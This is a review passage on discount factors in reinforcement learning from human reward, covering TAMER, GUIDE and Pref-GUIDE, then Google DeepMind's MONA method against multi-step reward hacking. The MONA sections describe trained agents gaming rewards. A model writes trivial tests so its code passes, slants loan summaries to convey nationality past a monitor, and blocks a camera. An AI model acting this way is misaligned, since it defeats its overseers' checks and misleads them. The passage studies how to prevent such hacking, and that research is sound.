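Knox and Stone acknowledge a confound in the first test. Robots with different discount factors behaved differently during training, so some may have visited more of the 10 test cells and received feedback there. A far-sighted robot that wandered more would do better because of that experience, regardless of its discount factor. The same could apply to the detour in the second test. Training robots with several discount factors on the same record of feedback, as Knox and Stone had done with mountain car, would give them all the same experience, but the trainer would have been responding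 to only one of them.

Planning was also unusually easy because the maze was small and the planner had a correct transition model, which included the jump from the water to the start. The planner could find a detour only if its map already included the obstacle, but a robot in a real building would first have to discover that a corridor was blocked. Knox and Stone caution that a different task, algorithm, set of instructions or way of giving reward might produce qualitatively different results.

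### Could an agent surpass its trainer?

Knox and Stone go further and suggest that an agent that learns the goal could find a policy far better than any its trainer had in mind. Their 2013 paper states in its preview of results that information about the goal leads agents to surpass what their trainers know, while their 2014 article says more cautiously that it has the potential to do so.

The experiment didn't test this. Every participant had already steered the robot to the water and could see the whole maze. The robots that got around the obstacle found a route their trainers hadn't taught, but the trainers could have found it too. A test would need a trainer who doesn't know the best route.

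The outcome of such a test would probably depend on how she gives reward. Suppose she knows a 10-move route to the water and has overlooked a five-move shortcut. If she gives 1 for every move along her route, and the model predicts 0 for the shortcut, a far-sighted robot gets more reward by staying on her route. If she gives 1 only on arrival, the shortcut brings that reward every five moves instead of every 10, and a robot with a correct map will take it. The robot can surpass her only if she rewards the result rather than the route, but the participants' accounts suggest that at least some trainers reward the route.

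## Does far-sighted learning from human reward work in large tasks?

The far-sighted robots succeeded in a maze small enough for VI-TAMER to recalculate the value of every cell about 40 times per move. With 30 cells and four possible actions in each, that is 4,800 action-value updates per move. If the maze also had 10 doors, each open or closed, a state would have to record every door as well as the robot's cell, so there would be 30 × 2¹⁰, or 30,720, states. At the same computing speed, one sweep through them would take about 20 seconds. It might take 19 sweeps for a reward at the water to affect the value of the starting state. That would take over six minutes, and the longest training sessions lasted six minutes. Each additional door would double the time.

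In mountain car, position and speed vary continuously, so there are infinitely many states and an agent can't sweep through them all. Agents for large tasks therefore spend most of their computing time on states they could reach soon. Knox and Stone call this local bias, and many standard algorithms, including Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning, have it.

### Planning near the current state

To measure the effect of local bias, Knox and Stone built a second version of their algorithm, aVI-TAMER (the "a" stands for asynchronous). It learns the human reward model in the same way but replaces the sweeps with simulated trips:

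1. The program starts from the robot's current cell and simulates 40 moves.
2. At each point on the trip, it picks a move it has not yet tried there. If it has tried them all, it picks the one with the highest sum of action value and a bonus for rarely tried moves. Programs that play Go use a similar rule.
3. It updates the action value of each move on the trip, using the predicted human reward and the value of the next state.
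4. It repeats this until the robot has to move, then takes the move with the highest action value.

A cell three moves away may get dozens of updates while a cell on the far side of the maze gets none.

### Why praise keeps the agent nearby

Uneven updates cause trouble because every value starts at 0 and most human reward is positive. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.1 for every move and γ = 0.99. All routes are then equally good, and with enough updates every cell would reach a value of 10. But each round of updates extends the calculation only one step further ahead, so after n rounds the value is 10(1 − 0.99ⁿ). After 20 rounds, a nearby cell has a value of about 1.8, while a distant cell without updates is still at 0. The robot therefore stays among the nearby cells, and planning from there raises their values further.

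If the predicted reward were −0.1, the values of the nearby cells would fall to −1.8 and the robot would leave for cells it had not yet evaluated.

This explains why a continuing task doesn't remove the problem. Adding a constant c to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but for an agent that is still learning its values, it has the same effect as lowering every starting value by c / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an extra 0.1 per step is equivalent to lowering every starting value by 10.

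The trainer can't easily correct this, because she can only judge moves the robot makes. If the robot never gets near the water, the human reward model never learns how much she would reward the last few moves, and those rewards would have led the robot there.

### What local planning did in the maze

Knox and Stone used new trainers to compare the two planners in the continuing maze, at γ = 0.99. Sessions ended after 10 arrivals or 450 moves.

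| Measure | Full planning (VI-TAMER) | Local planning (aVI-TAMER) |
|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 22 | 19 |
| Updates per move | About 4,800 | 589 (median) |
| Median moves before first reaching the water | 70 | 250 |
| Mean moves before first reaching the water | 93 | 272 |

The difference in time to first arrival is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), and so is the difference in how many robots reached the water all 10 times (p = 0.0001).

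The local planner also made far fewer updates, which could explain its poor results. Knox and Stone doubt this because each additional move multiplies the number of possible trips by four, so four times as many updates would let the planner search less than one move deeper.

A second comparison supports them. Both planners calculated values from the same four records of training with the full planner, taken up to the point where the human reward model favored the shortest route. The local planner simulated 1,000 trips per move, compared with about 15 in the live sessions, but many cells far from the robot's path still had their starting value of 0. The location of the updates therefore seems to matter more than their number.

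Restarting the task when the robot reached the goal didn't clearly help the local planner. Eighteen further trainers used the planner in an episodic version of the maze, and their robots did about as well as those in the continuing version. Of the robots that managed a perfect run in their first five attempts, four of 11 later relapsed in the continuing maze, compared with seven of nine in the episodic one (p = 0.09).

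One remedy is to start with high predicted rewards, so that unexplored places look attractive to the agent. But Knox and Stone warn that a robot that tries everything would keep doing things its trainer had just punished and seem unable to learn. They suggest starting from an estimate of the average reward instead, but they did not test this. Subtracting the average reward, as Naik and colleagues do with programmed rewards, should have a similar effect.

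### Mountain car with a restart

Knox and Stone also reused the 19 stored reward models from mountain car. They ran the same locally biased version of Sarsa(λ) as before, but sent the car back to the start whenever it reached the hilltop.

At every discount factor of 0.3 or more, the agents reached the top sooner in the continuing version than in the episodic one. The improvement grew from 4.7 steps per attempt at γ = 0.3 to 153.3 at γ = 0.99. Performance peaked at γ = 0.7, where the agents were 8.4 steps faster than at γ = 0, though that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.246). Performance fell steadily above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9.

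These agents had an advantage over the maze robots because their stored models already contained feedback about the final moves, from sessions in which the car had repeatedly reached the top. The agents also sometimes acted at random, which helps with exploration. Far-sighted agents still did badly, which suggests that missing feedback isn't the only obstacle.

The other obstacle is less clear. Local bias may have kept the agents from finding the best policy, or some loops may have yielded more reward per step than the route to the top, in which case even perfect planning would have failed.

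### A pit near the start

In the earlier experiments, an attempt ended only when the robot succeeded, so a trainer could teach a far-sighted robot to finish by punishing everything it did. In an experiment first published in 2013, Knox and Stone added a black pit, closer to the start than the water, to rule out this strategy. In the episodic version, falling into the pit ended the attempt. In the continuing version, both the pit and the water sent the robot back to the start.

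They tested both planners in both versions, at γ = 0.99. The success rates appear only in a chart, but the p-values and group sizes in the Knox and Stone article of 2014 fit only one set of counts:

| Planning | Task | Trainers | Robots that reached the water at least 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Continuing | 15 | 11 |
| Full | Episodic | 16 | 0 |
| Local | Continuing | 14 | 7 |
| Local | Episodic | 14 | 4 |

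With full planning, the restart made a large difference (p < 0.0001). With local planning, the difference was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.44), although Knox and Stone had expected the pit to widen it. They suspect that the pit also made the task easier in some ways, because trainers had to distinguish good endings from bad ones, and a robot that went to the pit first got feedback there that could help it find the water.

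### When worse planning helps

In the episodic version, the local planner did better than the full one, with four successes out of 14 compared with none out of 16 (p = 0.0365). Knox and Stone suggest that this was because the local planner was worse at finding positive circuits. A robot that fails to find the circuit with the most reward may go to the water instead, which is what the trainer wanted.

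The loop from the earlier example shows how this could happen. It earns 0.5 per step, while the five-step route to the goal earns 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the loop is worth 50 and the route 4.9, so a thorough planner chooses the loop. A planner that has calculated only the next five steps values the loop at about 2.5 and chooses the route, so incomplete planning in effect makes a far-sighted agent more short-sighted.

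The evidence for this effect is modest. The local planner's lead was not significant on the two other measures, the number of completed attempts (p = 0.06) and the time to first arrival (p = 0.52). But the explanation is plausible, and it implies that an agent may do well only because it hasn't yet learned to maximize its reward. In that case, a faster computer or a better algorithm would make the agent perform worse.

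Knox and Stone also note that a poor planner could do better with the wrong objective than with the right one. Their results show no sign of this. With local planning, more robots succeeded in the continuing version, where the objective was better suited to human reward.

Based on all these experiments, they advise that if a trainer might want to teach a task with a goal, the agent should either learn short-sightedly or treat the task as continuing. They recommend short-sighted learning for applications, because local bias is probably unavoidable in any task of realistic size. For research, they recommend far-sighted learning, since only a far-sighted agent can learn the goal and work out the route itself. How to do that in a complex task was an open problem in 2014.

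### GUIDE: adding human feedback to a programmed reward

Ten years later, *GUIDE* used a discount factor of 0.99 in tasks with camera-like images and continuous actions. Zhang, Ji and colleagues recruited 50 adults with no experience of the tasks or the algorithms. Each trainer rated the agent's behavior continuously by moving a mouse pointer up and down in a window, instead of pressing keys.

The agents learned three tasks:

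- **Bowling.** A modified version of the Atari game, with 10 rolls per attempt. The programmed reward was the number of pins hit.
- **Find Treasure.** The agent searched a maze of which it had seen only the parts it had explored. The programmed reward was −1 per step and +10 for reaching the treasure, and an attempt lasted at most 15 seconds.
- **Hide-and-Seek.** The agent chased a moving opponent through a maze, with the same rewards.

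At each step, the program adds the trainer's rating to the programmed reward:

r = r_human + r_programmed

*GUIDE* then maximizes the discounted sum with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard algorithm that learns action values and a policy together. To allow for the trainer's delay, it shifts every rating back by two seconds in Bowling and one second in the other tasks. The researchers chose these delays by trying the system themselves.

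While the trainer is giving feedback, a second neural network learns to predict her ratings. After 10 minutes she leaves, and the network's predictions replace her ratings for another 10 minutes of training. The network is a human reward model like TAMER's, but the agent doesn't need it while the trainer is present.

Zhang and colleagues compared *GUIDE* with DDPG and soft actor-critic (SAC), which used only the programmed reward, and with a version of Deep TAMER that they had adapted to continuous actions. All the methods did about equally well in Bowling. In the two navigation tasks, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher than DDPG's and up to 50 points higher than Deep TAMER's. GUIDE also matched the other algorithms' final performance in half the training time.

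The largest gains came from the 15 trainers who had scored highest on six tests of abilities such as reaction speed and mental rotation. Even their agents did not quite match DDPG trained with a detailed, hand-written reward for exploring the maze and approaching the target. The paper reports a significant correlation between trainers' test rankings and their agents' performance, but gives its size as 7.522, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

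These results show that untrained people can speed up learning in a visual task, but not that far-sighted learning was the reason. GUIDE differed from the Deep TAMER baseline in its discount factor, the form of its feedback and its use of programmed reward, and Zhang and colleagues did not test these differences separately.

### Pref-GUIDE: comparing ratings given close together

GUIDE trains a network to stand in for the trainer by predicting her ratings from what the agent sees and does. If her standards change during the session, similar behavior will get different ratings, and the network will learn an average that may suit neither period. Ji and Chen's *Pref-GUIDE* therefore ignores the absolute ratings and uses only the order of ratings given within a few seconds of each other.

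They reused the recordings of GUIDE's 50 trainers, with five minutes of feedback for Bowling and 10 for each of the other tasks. *Pref-GUIDE* converts a trainer's ratings into comparisons as follows:

1. Take 10 consecutive clips with their ratings, which together cover five seconds.
2. Form all 45 possible pairs of clips.
3. If the two ratings in a pair differ by less than 5% of the scale, record a tie. Otherwise, record a preference for the clip with the higher rating.
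4. Move forward by one clip and repeat.

Ratings run from −1 to 1, so the threshold for a tie is 0.1. If three clips are rated 0.30, 0.36 and 0.70, the first two tie and the third beats both. These comparisons stay the same if the trainer later becomes stricter and rates each clip 0.5 lower.

A 10-minute session contains about 1,200 ratings and yields nearly 54,000 comparisons. These contain less information than their count suggests, because the windows overlap and only about 10,800 of the pairs are different. The method also never directly compares an early clip with a late one, even if the trainer's standards have stayed the same.

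A reward model trained on these comparisons replaces the trainer's feedback when the trainer leaves. In the Pref-GUIDE Voting variant, the reward models of all 50 trainers score each pair, and the label is the average vote. If 30 models rate the first clip higher, 10 rate the second higher and 10 rate the two equally, the label is (30 + 5) / 50, or 0.7.

Ji and Chen continued training for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the other tasks, with five runs per result. Their baselines were GUIDE, DDPG with the sparse programmed reward and, in the navigation tasks, DDPG with the researchers' detailed reward. They present the scores as curves, which show the following pattern:

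| Feedback from | Single-trainer version of Pref-GUIDE | Voting version |
|---|---|---|
| The 15 trainers with the highest test scores | Better than GUIDE in all three tasks | Best of all methods |
| All 50 trainers | Slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure | Best of all methods |

The voting version beat even the detailed programmed reward in both navigation tasks. But each voting agent used feedback from 50 people, more than eight hours per navigation task, whereas each GUIDE agent used 10 minutes from one person. The extra data can't fully explain the voting version's results, because training a single model on all 50 people's comparisons worked less well than voting in the navigation tasks, although it worked better in Bowling.

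*Pref-GUIDE* provides stronger evidence that its method works than that trainers' standards drift. It shows pairs of nearly identical clips from different times with very different ratings. Changing standards would produce such pairs, but so would inattention, variable delays or a trainer who judges each action against the agent's recent behavior. Removing the five-second window lowered performance, which shows that comparing ratings given close together in time helps, whatever makes the ratings inconsistent.

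Ji and Chen don't give a discount factor, but they started from GUIDE's saved agents, so it was probably still 0.99. It is unclear how to choose a discount factor when the reward comes from comparisons of clips. Knox and colleagues suspected in 2022 that a program should discount as the person did when comparing them. But nobody can observe a person's discount factor, and psychologists and economists have found that people don't usually discount the future at a constant rate.

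### Did they solve the problem or avoid it?

GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE mostly avoid the conditions in which Knox and Stone's far-sighted agents failed. In Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek, the programmed reward is −1 per step and the trainer's rating is at most +1. Their sum can't be positive before the agent reaches its target, so the agent can't earn a positive total by looping while the trainer is rating. In Bowling, every attempt has 10 rolls, so the agent can't gain anything by prolonging it.

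Knox and Stone rejected this strategy of making reward negative until the task ends. It works here because the designers knew in advance that ending early always meant success.

Negative reward may also help with exploration, because values that start near 0 make unfamiliar places look better than familiar ones. Pref-GUIDE has less protection once the trainer has left, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of reward. Predicted reward could therefore outweigh the −1 unless the program limits its range.

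The tasks are large in that the agents have to interpret images and choose among infinitely many actions, which VI-TAMER could not do, but they are short. An attempt lasts at most 15 seconds, about as long as the shortest route through Knox and Stone's maze. If the agent makes a decision every half second, as the timing of the ratings suggests, that is about 30 steps. At γ = 0.99, a reward on the last step still has about three quarters of its full weight at the first step, so the agents are far-sighted relative to their task. The experiments don't test whether people can train an agent to plan over minutes or hours.

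Imitation learning, in which a program learns a reward from an expert's recorded behavior, has the same problem. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) traces the bias to the reward of 0 that programs usually give the end of an attempt, and proposes learning a reward for the end state too.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a simple test for this bias. An agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or end the attempt early. The reward for each step is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. A method biased toward ending early will still do well in the −1 version. GUIDE's navigation tasks resemble that version, so success on them is little guide to what would happen if most of the total reward were positive.

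Neither GUIDE nor Pref-GUIDE reports a direct test, which would remove the programmed reward, let people train visual agents live at several discount factors, and run each task with and without a restart.

### Results from 2026

No study from 2026 appears to have run this test either. Much recent work keeps a programmed reward and adds human judgment to it. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on the task reward plus a weighted prediction of human reward, and compares them with agents trained on the task reward alone. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats people's interventions as preferences that guide the policy directly, partly because combining interventions and the task reward in the same action values can weaken or distort the corrections.

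Other robot systems reward only success. In *EvoHIL* (2026), which covers six tasks on real robots, people take over when necessary and confirm when a task is complete. A program learns to recognize success from camera images and uses those confirmations to correct its errors. Since the robot gets no reward before it succeeds, it gains nothing by looping away from the goal unless the program misclassifies the loop as success. But people have to demonstrate and correct the behavior, because a reward at the end gives the robot little guidance on how to reach the goal.

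*ReF-HIL* changes how far ahead the robot looks by learning a set of action values, each covering a fixed number of future steps. This is meant to reduce the data needed for learning, but a fixed horizon would also limit the value of an endless loop. For example, a loop that earns 0.5 per step is worth at most 5 over 10 steps.

The closest recent work to learning from human reward alone is *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026). People rated recorded segments of behavior, and the researchers trained new agents on reward models fitted to those ratings. In both test domains, these agents learned significantly faster and earned more of the environment's own reward than agents trained with competing methods. But the raters never saw the new agents, so they could not respond if one started to exploit the reward model. The paper cites a review that found that fewer than half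 of the preference-based algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested on people other than their authors.

Some researchers are trying to do without the human trainer. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) argues that constant supervision limits how long and how widely robots can train, because people get tired, respond late and cost money. Its system starts from a single demonstration and replaces live human correction with an automatic method. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which a model that interprets images and text supplies the reward. Such a model can assess progress that is visible to a camera, but it has trouble distinguishing states that look alike, and the evidence from real robots is limited to a few tasks. Automatic feedback can continue for much longer than a person's,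 but if it rewards most steps and the task ends at the goal, a far-sighted agent still has a reason to avoid the goal and keep collecting reward, as it does with a human trainer.

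## Should the human look ahead while the agent stays short-sighted?

A short-sighted agent can still behave sensibly over the long run if the person judging its actions looks ahead, as TAMER assumes. AI safety researchers later adopted the same division of labor for a different reason: it gives an agent less to gain from long-term plans that people don't understand.

### Approval-directed agents

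Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 study on comparing clips, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly a person would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* expresses this as choosing the action a that maximizes V(a), how good the person would consider a on reflection. TAMER uses nearly the same rule but predicts a trainer's quick reaction instead of her considered opinion.

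Christiano expected mistakes to do less harm in this design. If a person rates actions carelessly, the agent behaves carelessly. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, may hide the problem from its user so it can keep pursuing that goal.

The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. In Christiano's example, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the person rating its actions knows whether it will. If she rates the best action 1 and any other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the agent drives across. If she instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a fatal one and 0.995 to the detour, the agent takes the detour, because crossing still has an expected rating of only 0.99.

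### MONA's objective

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed this idea into a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work, such as disabling a sensor now to collect undeserved reward later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the return:

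rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA maximizes only

r_I(sₜ, aₜ) + r_A(sₜ, aₜ)

Here r_I is the immediate reward from the task, and r_A, the approval, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a person, a group of people or another AI system. Neither term includes reward the agent actually receives later. If r_I is 0, the objective is essentially TAMER's. Because the agent never adds up approval across steps, it doesn't count the same expected reward several times.

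### How the incentive disappears

In one of the paper's tasks, for example, a language model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code, which is automatically scored with those same tests. The rating of the tests has a weight of 0.1, and the score for the code has a weight of 1.

Suppose thorough tests get a rating of 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8. The model's code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones.

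| Choice in the first step | Weighted reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Trivial tests | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the total rewards, so it teaches the model to write trivial tests. MONA splits the attempt into two one-step attempts before it updates the model. The reward for the code then affects only how the model writes code, and the choice of tests depends only on the rewards for the tests themselves, which are 0.08 for trivial tests and 0.09 for the alternative. The overseer only has to like trivial tests slightly less, even if she doesn't realize that they make cheating possible.

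Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version using a diagram in which arrows run from an action to everything it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to something it is trying to maximize. Such paths run through every later state and reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, but in MONA they end at the current step's reward. The overseer's approval is still on a path, so the agent has an incentive to make its action look good to the overseer.

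The proof is about incentives and does not guarantee good behavior. An agent may still take the first step of a reward hack because that step happens to earn high approval.

### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. They gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards, so the methods differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier steps.

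In the programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash trained on 649 problems and wrote 10 tests for each. A second copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not told to check how much they covered. Gemini could already solve most of the problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

Across 10 runs, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more of the measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on a hidden set of good tests. After about 500 training steps, it typically wrote the same trivial test 10 times. For one sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code for that problem used Python's sorting function.

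In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, why the MONA agent didn't also write trivial tests, since these can be perfectly correct. Lindner said the model rating the tests probably gave higher ratings to more comprehensive ones, even without instructions to do so. The team did not test a reward for correctness alone. The agent's incentive to write good tests therefore probably came from the overseer's ratings, while MONA only removed the incentive to write bad ones.

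In the second environment, Gemini summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. The correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary.

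MONA scored about 0.4 over five runs, and ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above it. Neither agent set off the monitor. When the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and MONA's stayed the same. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a woman who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, its summary praised her low debt if she was Welsh and warned about her lack of spare income if she was English.

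The researchers also gave the summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini. Early in the agent's training, the copy could exploit the slanted tone about as well as the agent could. Later the agent did better than the copy, which suggests that the agent's two steps had adapted to each other.

The monitor mattered little. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the results were similar. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject. The experiment is therefore good evidence that cutting off later reward prevents this kind of coordination, but weak evidence about how useful the approval was.

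The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 by 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. An attempt ends after 50 steps, or when a camera detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both.

The approval came from the value function of a policy that does the task as intended. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. Agents that optimized over more steps learned to block the camera. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still did so without cheating.

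They repeated the comparison with neural networks, averaging 10 runs per method. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from the data they released. Ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of attempts and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while MONA cheated in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%. In a further test, MONA training started from a policy that always cheated and removed the cheating, so it can correct an agent that has already discovered the trick. But the approval came from a policy that already had the right solution, which a real overseer often won't have.

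### What an agent can still do in one step

MONA doesn't prevent an agent from cheating within a single step. In the programming task, some agents wrote code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. A penalty of 0.002 per character discouraged this, so 100 extra characters lowered the reward by 0.2. Other kinds of cheating also take only one step, such as a chatbot flattering its user or an agent misleading its overseer about what an action will do.

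Lindner told Filan that such cheating is easier to detect because an agent has fewer ways to deceive people in one step than in 10. But if one step is an entire software project, the agent can carry out a complicated plan before anyone judges it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to use steps small enough to evaluate accurately, though they admit that nobody knows how small that would be for an agent far more capable than people. In 2025, they did not recommend MONA for that year's systems, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

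### Can the agent do better than the person judging it?

An agent that depends on a person's approval may never learn a good plan that she can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts were baffled by the move at first but later considered it brilliant. AlphaGo would have had difficulty learning it if it had been trained with MONA.

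The agent can still surpass the person to some extent. Suppose a chess player can accurately estimate her chance of winning from any position, but often picks a move without considering every option. An agent that uses her estimates to compare every move will play at least as well as she does. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for any task in which the approval equals the expert's own value function. If the expert's policy is the best possible, the agent's will be too. Real people's estimates contain errors, so the method may not achieve this in practice.

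Filan thinks Move 37 is a weaker objection than it looks, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Some opening moves discovered by Go programs are better examples, because they looked wrong until people had played out perhaps 10 more moves. Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgment to see how far it could surpass that amateur. Lindner liked the idea, but nobody seems to have published such a test. Lindner's optimism comes from the experience that research proposals are much easier to evaluate than to write.

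### When the outcome affects the approval

MONA works only if the overseer judges an action without seeing what it leads to. Otherwise, the approval can bring back the incentive that MONA removed. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to form the approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer forms the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help her finish the task herself | Excludes plans she couldn't carry out |
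| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Excludes plans whose benefits she can't see |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee high reward without revealing that it comes from cheating |
| Finishes the task herself, usually in a simulation, and checks the result | The agent can nudge her into completing a reward hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulation | Similar incentives to ordinary reinforcement learning |
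| Has the agent finish the task for real | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be best in many cases. They also tested a version of the fourth in the loan task. An untrained copy of Gemini made a decision from each summary, and the result of that decision was used as the summary's approval. The agent was still short-sighted, but it learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would respond to nationality.

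This result conflicts with the recommendation of Liang and colleagues, who found that chatbots gave more truthful advice when evaluators saw a simulated outcome before rating them. Farquhar and colleagues respond that misleading a customer is a single-step problem, and that designers of future, highly capable systems should solve it by other means. The two experiments test different mistakes. A shopper who rates a chatbot too early may believe a false claim. If an overseer waits for the result, they may reward a success without seeing how the agent achieved it. Designers have to decide which mistake is more likely in their task.

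An overseer can also make the second mistake by imagining an outcome she hasn't seen. Filan describes an objection that Richard Ngo raised in 2020. An AI system writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer imagines the finished book selling well. She doesn't realize that the book will be clever propaganda and that this is why it will sell. Her approval then rewards the first step of a plan she would reject if she understood it.

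Lindner agreed that a policy like this could be optimal under MONA, but considered it unlikely that training would find it. The overseer would have to foresee the good result but not the bad method, because she would have no reason to approve if she foresaw neither and would object if she foresaw both. Filan replied that this could easily happen with delegation. An overseer may correctly expect a new company to make a profit without being able to predict how. Lindner said the team had no general solution and that designers would have to avoid this kind of approval. The objection therefore stands for tasks in which results are easier to predict than methods.

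### Can an agent exploit a learned approval model?

People can't rate every action, so most systems would need a learned model of their approval. MONA doesn't protect against errors in that model. Wolf and colleagues' language models exploited such errors even though each reply counted as a single action.

Heath tried learned approval in Camera Dropbox. This appears to be the only published follow-up experiment. One simple classifier estimated the probability that a situation and action belonged to intended behavior, and another did the same for cheating. Approval was the first probability minus the second.

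The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of attempts. Its average score was −0.363, not much better than the −0.5 an agent gets for using up all 50 steps without pushing in a box. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared to about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each setting once. Cheating requires two boxes, so an agent that can barely push one into a hole is unlikely to manage it. Longer training might improve the agent's performance or teach it to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show whether learned approval is safe.

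### How people weigh the future

Even an honest and well-informed person has to decide how much a later benefit is worth. The usual weight, γᵗ, falls by the same percentage at every step. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, cite many behavioral studies in which a hyperbolic formula describes people better:

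weight = 1 / (1 + kt)

A larger k means less patience. If k = 1 and t is in days, the weight falls by half on the first day, but by only about 8% between day 10 and day 11.

This uneven decline can make people change their minds as a reward gets closer. Suppose someone can have a reward worth 5, or wait three days longer for one worth 10. The table shows the present value of each option, depending on how far away the smaller reward is.

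| Smaller reward arrives in | Hyperbolic, k = 1: smaller and larger | Exponential, γ = 0.7: smaller and larger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 5 and 2.5 | 5 and 3.43 |
| 2 days | 1.67 and 1.67 | 2.45 and 1.68 |
| 10 days | 0.45 and 0.71 | 0.14 and 0.10 |

Ten days ahead, the person who discounts hyperbolically prefers to wait for the larger reward, but she takes the smaller one when it is available immediately. This preference reversal can't happen with exponential discounting, because an extra delay multiplies both values by the same factor.

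A short-sighted agent inherits these preferences from its trainer. For example, an assistant might plan someone's work and maximize only her approval of its current action. Ten days ahead, she approves of scheduling a difficult project with a large payoff. When the day comes, she prefers an easier task that pays off immediately, so the assistant drops the project. For a more patient trainer with k = 0.1, the larger reward would be worth 10/1.3, or about 7.7, even on the day itself, and the assistant would keep to the plan. The agent has γ = 0 in both cases, so how far ahead it effectively looks depends on the trainer.

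A program that models people doesn't necessarily need the hyperbolic formula. Moore and colleagues simulated an AI system that encourages people to pursue a distant goal, such as recovering through physical therapy. They approximated each person's discounting with

γ = 1 / (1 + k)

This weight equals the hyperbolic weight one step ahead and is lower after that. With k = 1, for example, it is 0.125 three steps ahead, while the hyperbolic weight is 0.25. The program therefore tends to underestimate people's patience, which makes it less likely to withhold encouragement from someone who needs it.

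When the program also had to learn how actions changed the person's situation, this approximation worked better than a hyperbolic model, even though the simulated people discounted hyperbolically. With the hyperbolic model, the program predicted their values more accurately but more often failed to intervene when necessary. When the program already knew the effects of actions, it did as well with the hyperbolic model as a program with perfect information.

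These simulated people never judged an agent, and Moore and colleagues did not model preference reversals. Most of the behavioral evidence comes from one-off choices between rewards. It is not known whether trainers discount in the same way when they judge an agent's actions, often only seconds before the consequences. If they do, a designer could ask the trainer to approve a whole plan in advance and have the agent keep to it, much as people commit to a decision before temptation arises. But the agent would then sometimes have to ignore the trainer's current disapproval, and she may have changed her mind for a good reason.
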